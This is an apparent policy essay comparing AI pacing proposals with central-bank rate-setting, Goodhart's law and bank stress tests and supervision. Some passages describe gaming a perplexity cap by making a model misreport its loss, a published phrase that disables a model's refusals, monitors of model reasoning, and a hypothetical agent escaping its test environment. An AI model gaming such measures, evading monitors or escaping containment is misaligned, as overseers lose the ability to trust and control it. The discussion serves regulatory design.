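A new statute avoids that problem only if it also survives a change of government. The Clean Air Act made regulation depend on an agency's finding of danger, so an administration that disliked the regulation could attack the finding. ARI would write its five kinds of risk into the law, and a regulator could add to them but not remove any. ARI would also have the law expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would force legislators to update the text, which they have seldom done with environmental laws, but if Congress deadlocked, every limit would lapse at once.

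## How central banks adjust policy as conditions change

The Federal Reserve can change its main setting, a short-term interest rate, at any of eight scheduled meetings a year without a new law, whereas changing an environmental limit can take years of rule-making and litigation. The Federal Reserve's speed makes monetary policy an attractive model for regulating AI, but few authors have worked out the analogy.

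### One decision in June 2022

In 1977 Congress told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but gave no numbers for them. In January 2012 the Fed's rate-setting committee defined stable prices as inflation of 2% a year over the longer run. It has never set a fixed number for employment, because the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain changes over time and nobody can observe it directly.

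Before each meeting, the Fed's staff prepare forecasts and the regional Reserve Banks collect reports from local businesses. By the June 2022 meeting, inflation had reached 6.3% on the Fed's preferred index, and officials had hinted that they would raise interest rates by half a percentage point. Four days before the meeting, new figures showed consumer prices rising faster than forecasters expected, and a preliminary survey suggested that households had begun to expect higher inflation for years to come. The committee voted 10 to 1 to raise rates by 0.75 points, to a range of 1.5–1.75%. Esther George, president of the Kansas City Reserve Bank, dissented because she preferred an increase of 0.5 points.

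That range is a target for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. The Fed influences this rate through the interest it pays banks on the money they keep at the Fed, rather than by ordering banks to charge a set rate. It raised the interest it pays to 1.65%. A bank has little reason to lend to another bank for much less than it can earn at the Fed without risk, so the market rate rose almost at once. Mortgages and business loans became more expensive, which slows spending and, often after a year or more, inflation.

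The committee published its reasons and the names of the voters the same day, and the chair took questions from reporters. Detailed minutes followed three weeks later. By then, the final results of the household survey had shown a smaller rise in expected inflation than the preliminary results. The committee could have reversed course at its next meeting, six weeks after the first, if it thought it had overreacted. But inflation was still high, so it raised the rate by another 0.75 points.

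### A formula for the interest rate

The economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula for such decisions in *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993):

rate = neutral real rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − target) + ½ × output gap

The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy produces more than it can sustain. If the neutral rate is 2, inflation is 3, the target is 2 and the output gap is 1, the formula gives

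2 + 3 + ½ × (3 − 2) + ½ × 1 = 6%

If inflation rises to 4%, the formula gives 7.5%. The interest rate goes up by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, because borrowers care about what a loan costs after inflation. If the rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, and the extra spending would push prices up further.

Taylor's formula closely matched the Fed's actual decisions from 1987 to 1992, but he did not want a committee to follow it mechanically, partly because two of its inputs are estimates. Athanasios Orphanides went back to the figures officials had in the 1970s and found that they had thought the American economy was much further below its capacity than later data showed. If officials in the example above had put the output gap at −3 instead of 1, the formula would have given 4% instead of 6%. The formula also doesn't account for banking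 panics, and in a deep recession it can give an impossible rate. With no inflation and an output gap of −6, it gives −2%, but savers would rather hold cash than pay a bank 2% a year to keep their money.

The inflation of 2021–2023 gives evidence both for and against following the Taylor rule. With inflation at 6% and no output gap, the rule sets the interest rate at 10%, far above the peak of 5.25–5.5% that the Fed reached in July 2023. Inflation still fell below 3% by the end of that year, with unemployment under 4%, partly because supply chains had recovered. Following the rule exactly would probably have put many people out of work for little benefit. But the Fed would also have started raising rates in 2021, instead of keeping them near zero until March 2022, months after inflation had passed 5%.

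### Why a committee might want its hands tied

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a well-meaning government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by committing to a rule in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

Suppose a central bank promises inflation of 2%, and workers agree their wages for the year. Inflation that they did not expect makes their labour cheaper, so firms hire more people. Let x be the number of points by which inflation exceeds 2%, and e the excess that workers expect. If each unexpected point creates jobs worth 4 units, and the harm from inflation is x², the bank wants to maximise

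4(x − e) − x²

Once wages are fixed, the bank can no longer change e, and the expression is largest at x = 2. The bank therefore chooses 4% inflation whatever workers expected. Workers can do the same calculation, so they expect 4% and demand wages to match. Nobody is surprised, so firms hire no extra workers, and the bank's loss is 4, compared with zero if it had been unable to break its promise.

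Kydland and Prescott also gave an example from outside economics. A government announces that it will not protect houses on a flood plain. People correctly expect that the government will find dams worthwhile once enough houses are standing, so they build there anyway.

Most central banks commit to an inflation target but keep their discretion over the interest rate. The public can check whether they meet the target. Many governments have also protected central bankers from pressure by politicians who want low interest rates before an election.

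The flood-plain problem would apply to a limit on AI. A government can easily promise to hold back models above a certain capability before any exist. The promise is much harder to keep once a developer has built the data centres, has customers waiting and is ready to train one. Developers who expect the government to relax the limit will invest accordingly, and their investment makes the government more likely to relax it.

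### Target, indicator and lever

A central bank has a target, measurements of how far the economy is from it, and an instrument that influences the economy. The table lists each part of the Fed's policy cycle beside its nearest equivalent for AI in late 2026.

| Part of the cycle | Federal Reserve | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Stable prices and maximum employment | No US law sets one |
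| Target | 2% inflation | Capabilities that do not outrun safeguards, with no agreed number |
| Indicator | Price indexes, unemployment, forecasts | Test scores, or how well a model predicts text |
| Lever | Interest paid to banks | Voluntary delays, and proposed caps on training or computing power |
| Schedule | Eight meetings a year | Each company decides for itself |

No regulator has a tool for AI that works like an interest rate. The Fed supplies the money that banks use to settle their debts to one another, so it can change the price of credit for everyone without inspecting individual loans. AI developers depend on computing power much as banks depend on that money, but private companies make the chips and own most of the data centres. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI order developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Officials would have to enforce such an order company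 by company, and nobody knows how much a given order would slow progress.

The Fed can also tolerate more mistakes than an AI authority could. Its mistakes cause people to lose jobs and savings, but if it sets a rate too high, it can cut it the next month. If an AI authority set its limit too loosely, a model might help someone start an epidemic, or thieves might copy its weights, and tightening the limit afterwards would not undo either. The authority therefore could not safely find the right limit by trial and error.

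Interest in an adjustable brake on AI nevertheless grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes "pacing" much as an economist might describe monetary policy, with a country going faster when it is comfortable with its security and resilience and slower when it is not. Leicht adds that no one knows how to do this.

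### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal for an indicator. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss over many tokens, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

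Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from this training, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He predicts "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68–0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). He also expects some current methods of checking models to work less well by then. He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

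OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair as long as nobody has specified the safeguards. Interest rates have no fixed ceiling either, but the public can judge each decision against the 2% target. Without such a target, limits on AI can change to suit the company. Unlike interest rates, which the Fed both raises and lowers, these limits would only loosen, one milestone at a time, which makes them more like approval regulation for a whole generation of models.

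Perplexity has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in existing AI laws because it falls when a company finds a more efficient training method, an improvement that compute thresholds miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator at the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Comparing companies' models is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one developer's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,300, the average losses per token are 0.9 and 0.69, and the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's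 models closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would solve most of the problem.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces his figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability.

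| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by more than 15 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a regulator that tracked only loss would have focused on GPT-4.5 when o3 warranted more concern.

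Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could shift the number by changing how they set up the training or format the test. He argues that they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover and which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. He would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

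In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a line that predicts each model's score on another capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. A cap on perplexity would therefore have left 6.9 / 13.3, or 52%, of the progress untouched. The margin of error is wide (35% to 75%) because the sample is so small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

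### What happened to money targets

Central banks have already tried to steer by an indicator that stopped working. In the 1970s many economists believed that controlling the quantity of money would control inflation. Their reasoning rested on an identity:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average pound or dollar changes hands. If it is stable, money growth of 8% and output growth of 2% imply inflation of about 6%. If velocity falls by 5% in the same year, inflation is only about 1%. A central bank that tightens policy because money grew by 8% will then slow the economy unnecessarily.

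In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. Britain soon provided an example. A scheme nicknamed the "corset" penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, so banks arranged for companies to borrow through channels that did not count. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books and the official measure of money jumped. It grew by about 19% in the first year of a new plan with a target of 7–11%. Inflation still fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983, during a severe recession. By 1987 the government had dropped the target. Canada's central bank also gave up its money target, though its governor, Gerald Bouey, said the target had abandoned the bank.

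Perplexity could fail in the same ways. Reinforcement learning is comparable to velocity, since it changes how much capability a developer gets from a given loss. Ivanov's 52% comes from a period without a cap on perplexity. Under a cap, companies would move their researchers to methods it did not cover, and the figure would probably rise.

Deliberate gaming is also easy. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, note that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but a subtler version might pass. Suppose a developer with a true loss of 0.69 makes its model assign a probability of one in a million to the correct token in 1% of cases. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, so the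 average rises to 0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.82, well outside Pachocki's zone. Auditors could read the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues warn that it may still be unclear what counts as gaming when a company changes its training objective for other reasons.

Larsen and colleagues also describe an effect much like the end of the corset. Companies under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit were relaxed, or one company broke it, these stored discoveries could very quickly bring capabilities close to their old trend. Spies could also steal the discoveries in the meantime. They still support a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay would give people more time and developers could improve a flawed standard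 later.

Central banks escaped Goodhart's law, to the extent they did, by targeting inflation itself. New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target around 1990, and many countries followed. Statisticians measure inflation every month or quarter, so a central bank soon learns whether its policy has worked. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, so AI regulators have to rely on proxies.

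### Six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced two small voluntary steps to slow Anthropic's own AI development. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of its own successors.

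These steps may slow AI only a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei suggests for the industry delayed it by 126 days, less than the extra year or two he had hoped for. Researchers lose little by waiting because they keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

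These numbers come from a model of events that have never happened, so they are much less reliable than a central bank's inflation forecast. They also leave out the training delay, which gives six extra weeks for security work. That work may prevent a theft whether or not the delay changes the date of superintelligence.

Critics who want a full stop find the steps almost pointless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He calls a six-week delay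 very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The close race also makes a voluntary delay hard to sustain, because each week sets back the company that waits and helps those that do not, whereas an interest rate applies to every bank at once.

The proposal closest to a policy tool that a regulator could adjust is a cap on the computing power companies use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log everything its chips do, sort the work by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable. A cap would shift some of this to safety research and serving customers, and whoever set it could raise or lower it as the evidence changed. Larsen and Dean roughly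 estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If the cap were lifted, companies could immediately move the chips back.

The proposal would depend on sorting capability work correctly from other work. A company could label capability research as safety work, or train new models on the answers it gives to customers. In the longer version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen concede that basic disclosure would not be enough to prevent this, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Westover and Sheffield, in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), would count doubtful cases as capability work. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would leave nothing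 to relabel but would also restrict safety research.

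## Bank supervision and stress tests

A cap on the computing power that AI developers use for new capabilities would work only if outsiders could check how each company labels its work. Bank regulators employ examiners who do this kind of checking. They read a bank's internal records throughout the year and monitor the company rather than any single product. A bank needs a licence to open, but after that it can usually launch a new kind of loan without having it tested first.

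### Examiners and secret grades

Regulators assign a full-time team to each of the largest American banks, and some examiners have desks in the bank's offices. They read board papers, loan files and risk managers' reports, and they can question the bank's staff. A bank cannot withhold a document from them on the grounds that it is a trade secret.

Examiners also grade the bank. They rate an ordinary bank from 1 (best) to 5 based on its capital, the quality of its loans, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market prices. The grades are secret, and a bank that reveals its own grade breaks the law. Regulators fear that depositors who learned of a bad grade would rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Because of this secrecy, outsiders seldom learn whether examiners noticed a problem until the bank has failed.

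When examiners find a fault, they usually start with a written warning and a deadline. If the bank does not correct the fault, the agency can negotiate an informal agreement, then issue a public order, and finally impose fines or remove executives. A bank stays in business while its examiners deliberate, so it has less reason to hurry than a drug company waiting for approval.

### What bank capital is

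Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, mostly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Suppose a bank owns assets worth 1,500 and owes 1,380 to depositors and other lenders. Its capital is the difference, 120. If loans worth 50 go bad, capital falls to 70 and the depositors lose nothing. If loans worth 130 go bad, the bank can no longer repay everyone.

Some assets are more likely to lose value than others, so regulators weight them by risk. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the usual weights as 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most loans to companies. If the bank holds 300 of government bonds, 400 of mortgages and 800 of company loans, its risk-weighted assets are

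300 × 0 + 400 × 0.5 + 800 × 1 = 1,000

Its capital ratio is therefore 120 / 1,000, or 12%. The legal minimum is 4.5%.

### A stress test step by step

The capital ratio describes a bank's current condition, while a stress test estimates how much capital the bank would keep through a hypothetical crisis. The Federal Reserve writes the scenario, collects data from each bank and runs its own models to project losses and income over about two years. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, share prices fall by 58%, commercial property prices by 39% and house prices by 30%.

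Suppose the models predict that the example bank would lose 95 on its loans and investments and earn 60 from the rest of its business, for a net loss of 35. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its ratio falls to

(120 − 35) / 1,000 = 8.5%

The bank passes easily, but the fall of 3.5 percentage points also determines how much extra capital it must hold from then on. This extra capital, called the stress capital buffer, equals the largest projected fall plus a year of dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher. If the bank plans to pay dividends of 3, or 0.3% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5 + 0.3 = 3.8%. Adding the legal minimum of 4.5% brings its total requirement to 8.3%. A bank that entered the crisis with 8.3% could take the loss, pay the dividends and still meet the legal minimum.

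If the bank's ratio drops below 8.3%, the rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The test therefore makes risky business more expensive without forbidding any particular loan.

In the 2026 test, 32 large banks had projected losses of nearly $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Every bank stayed above the minimum. The 1.6-point decline was the smallest since the buffer began in 2020. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the smaller decline to higher projected income from high interest rates rather than to lower losses. It also points out that interest rates always fall in the hypothetical recession, so the test doesn't cover a recession in which they stay high.

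### New rules for the tests

Banks had long complained that their requirements jumped from year to year and that they could not examine the models behind them. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Fed for more say in the tests. In April 2025, the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed opening its models and scenarios to public comment. In February 2026, it froze every bank's buffer until 2027 so that new buffers would come from models the public had commented on. As a result, the 2026 test did not change any bank's requirement.

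Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had earlier led the Fed's bank supervision, voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) argued that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that the freeze at "outdated levels" showed this was already happening.

The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models, and averaging will start in 2028. It estimates that requirements will vary about half as much from year to year, with little change in their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, in Chinese). Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, thinks the Fed should stop setting capital requirements with an "increasingly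 hollow" exercise and instead use the tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Publishing the Fed's models for public comment can expose mistakes in them. It also lets banks see which risks the models underestimate, and a bank can then take more of those risks without needing more capital. AI evaluators have the same problem, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing the pass mark and keeping the questions secret.

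Averaging does little harm when results move up and down by chance, but the Levy Economics Institute notes that it delays the response to a lasting trend. If a bank's projected fall is 2 points one year and 5 the next, its buffer before dividends will be 3.5% instead of 5%. The delay would be serious for AI. If a model's score on a dangerous task rose from 4 to 8 in a year, the average would be 6, and it would stay below the latest score for as long as scores kept rising.

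### Banks whose failure would spread

When a large bank fails, it can bring down other banks that lent to it or send payments through it. Regulators therefore score the biggest banks on their size, complexity, business abroad, links to other institutions and how hard they would be to replace. Eight American banks score high enough to count as "global systemically important banks", and each must hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The surcharge reflects the damage a bank's failure would do to everyone else, while the stress test measures the danger to the bank itself.

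Large banks must also write plans, known as living wills, for their own orderly closure. A plan lists the services customers cannot do without and explains how the bank would keep them running while it sold or shut the rest. In 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks as not credible. The plans are also hard to use. Swiss regulators had one for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but the government arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

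Another set of rules forces regulators to act as a bank weakens. In the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Many made risky loans with insured deposits, and the cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring increasingly strict steps, called "prompt corrective action". The table simplifies these rules by using only the ratio above, except in the last row.

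| Bank's capital | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 6.5% or more | No restrictions |
| 4.5% to 6.5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| 3% to 4.5% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth and dividends |
| Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
| 2% or less of all assets, unweighted | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Requiring supervisors to take set actions as a bank's capital ratio falls leaves them less room to delay in the hope that the bank will recover. This works only if the reported ratio falls while the bank can still be saved.

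### The tests of 2009

The Fed ran its first big public stress test in the spring of 2009, when investors no longer trusted banks' own accounts of their losses. It tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and estimated that they would lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession deepened. Ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever private investors would not, so the Fed could publish bad results without starting a panic. Most of the ten raised the money privately within months.

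European regulators had worse results with a similar method. In July 2010 they passed Ireland's two largest banks, and by November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a rescue in October. Neither year's scenario included a government defaulting on its debts, which was investors' greatest fear.

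Large American banks' capital ratios rose from 5% to 12% or more after the financial crisis, according to Barr, whose figure is reported by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. He believes stress tests contributed directly to the rise. Other rules also became stricter over those years, so the tests were not the only cause.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low.

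When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. If the example bank's 300 of government bonds lost a fifth of their value, the loss would be 60, half its capital. But accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it intends to keep them until they mature, and government bonds have a risk weight of zero. So the bank's reported capital ratio would stay at 12% until withdrawals forced it to sell the bonds, and then the ratio would drop to 6%.

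By the end of 2022, SVB's unrecorded losses on such bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. It still reported a capital ratio of about 12%, so the mandatory interventions for banks with low capital did not apply. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and tried to raise new capital. Deposit insurance covered only 6% of its deposits. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

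In its own review, published that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and, when they did identify problems, had not made it fix them quickly enough. SVB had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. Bankregblog's post *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* highlights the review's finding that supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement action, partly because they sought consensus. They were also preparing to lower the bank's grade for interest-rate risk, but SVB failed before they finished.

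The stress tests would probably not have helped. SVB was due to take its first one in 2024 under the rules for banks of its size, and a scenario with falling interest rates would have raised the value of its bonds.

Officials disagree about why the supervisors were slow. Barr's 2023 review partly blamed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for all but the largest banks, and a shift at the Fed towards less assertive supervision. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) describes how the relaxed rules lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements. The Fed's inspector general instead stressed in the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that the supervisory approach had not changed as the bank became riskier. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) noted that the inspector general did not list a less assertive culture among the causes.

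In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of an outside review by the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the consultants concluded supervisors knew or should have known of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners had believed doing nothing was personally safer than acting and being wrong, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Bowman said the 2018 law had not caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history and pave the way for deregulation.

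The Fed has not released the full Starling report. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the preliminary version mainly reassesses three earlier government reviews. It therefore gives little new reason to prefer Bowman's explanation to Barr's. Both sides accept that supervisors had enough information to act a year before the failure. The Fed now requires examination teams to report monthly on matters where they were unsure whether to act. Bowman has also cut the supervision division by about 30%, which leaves fewer people to follow up on those reports.

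### Examiners inside an AI developer

Supervision would cover a developer's own use of unreleased models, which approval at release misses. An examiner with access to the company's records could see which models were in use and what they were allowed to do. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* makes the related criticism that testing before release is only a single point of intervention in a long chain of development and use.

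Examiners could also see test results that a developer would rather not publish, including the attempts a model failed before it passed. They could compare records of chip use with the company's claims about safety research, and interview employees who work on security. They could ask, as bank examiners routinely do, what the company's own risk staff warned about and what managers did next.

The United States has about five frontier developers, so a regulator could keep a resident team in each. It would need less secrecy than bank supervisors do, because customers who learn of a bad grade cannot cause a run on a developer. It could publish the grades and the number of overdue warnings, but would have to keep descriptions of unrepaired security flaws secret. If SVB's 31 warnings had been public, depositors might have fled earlier, but they might also have forced the bank to change while it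 was smaller.

The reluctance Starling described would probably be worse in AI. An examiner who halts a training run by mistake causes a visible and expensive delay, whereas one who lets a dangerous run continue may never hear about it again. The law could reverse these incentives, for example by turning a serious warning into a restriction after 60 days unless a senior official signs a waiver and gives reasons.

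### In place of capital

Capital gives bank supervisors a single, imperfect measure of a bank's margin of safety, and a dollar of it can absorb a loss from any source. AI has no agreed measure of a safety margin. The table lists four possible substitutes for capital.

| Candidate | What it could absorb | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money set aside for damages | Claims from people harmed | Cannot undo a death, and a large disaster would exhaust it |
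| Distance below a dangerous test score | Small errors in testing and small later improvements | Nobody knows which score is dangerous |
| Spare safeguards | The failure of one safeguard | One attack may defeat several |
| Speed of shutdown | Harm that builds up over hours or days | No use once someone has copied the weights |

A reserve of money held by AI developers is the closest match to bank capital, but it is also the least useful of the possible equivalents against the worst harms. It would still help pay for smaller accidents, and setting its size according to risk would give developers a reason to be careful.

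Spare safeguards are the best candidate for a stress test. Suppose a developer screens its customers, trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and filters the answers, and each safeguard stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. Out of 1,000 attacks,

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

gets through. Now imagine a crisis in which someone publishes a phrase that stops the model from refusing. With two safeguards left, 10 attacks get through. If the same phrase also fools the filter, 100 do. A regulator could set a limit on how many attacks may succeed after the worst single failure, and require another safeguard from a developer that exceeded it, much as the Fed requires more capital from a bank with a large projected fall.

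These figures could not be combined into one ratio for the whole company. A filter that stops questions about viruses does nothing to prevent the theft of the weights or to restrain a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Each danger would need its own scenario and its own limit. The results would also go out of date as attackers learned new methods. They would cover only failures the regulator had imagined, much as the European tests left out a government default.

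Without an equivalent of the capital ratio, automatic intervention in AI would have to depend on events. For example, if an AI agent broke out of its test environment, the law could suspend the model's internal use until examiners agreed to its return. Intervention would not have to wait for accountants to record a loss, as it did under Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio. The rule would depend on honest records, and developers would be tempted to define a breakout narrowly, so examiners would need to read the underlying logs themselves.

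Systemic designation is easier to copy because it depends on who relies on a company. An ordinary outage at a developer whose model runs in thousands of hospitals and banks could do widespread damage, even if the model was far from the frontier. A regulator could score dependence much as bank regulators do, with the most emphasis on how quickly customers could switch to another model. It could also require a closure plan. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell its model weights to the highest bidder, so the plan would have to settle who guarded them and who could buy them.

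### Auditors instead of examiners

American governments have so far turned to private auditors. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and makes the yearly audits compulsory a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the laws of California and New York, which rely mostly on what developers report about themselves.

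The Illinois law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, update it every year and include risks from the internal use of models, according to BillTrack50, a service that summarises bills. The law therefore covers some of what resident examiners would see, though auditors visit only occasionally. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), auditors must be competent, have no financial interest in the outcome and see unredacted material, and the developer may not tie their pay to the result.

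CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that while the legislature was debating the bill, state senator John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then specified who could audit and what an audit had to include. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards that took decades to develop, and AI auditors have nothing comparable. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but the developer wrote the framework and could have made commitments that are easy to meet.

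The White House has relied on the voluntary accord of September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a self-regulatory framework. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in December:

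- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The audits themselves have no set date. The order is also odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check. Hiring early would make sense if the auditors helped judge whether the standards were strict enough, but the schedule does not require them to.

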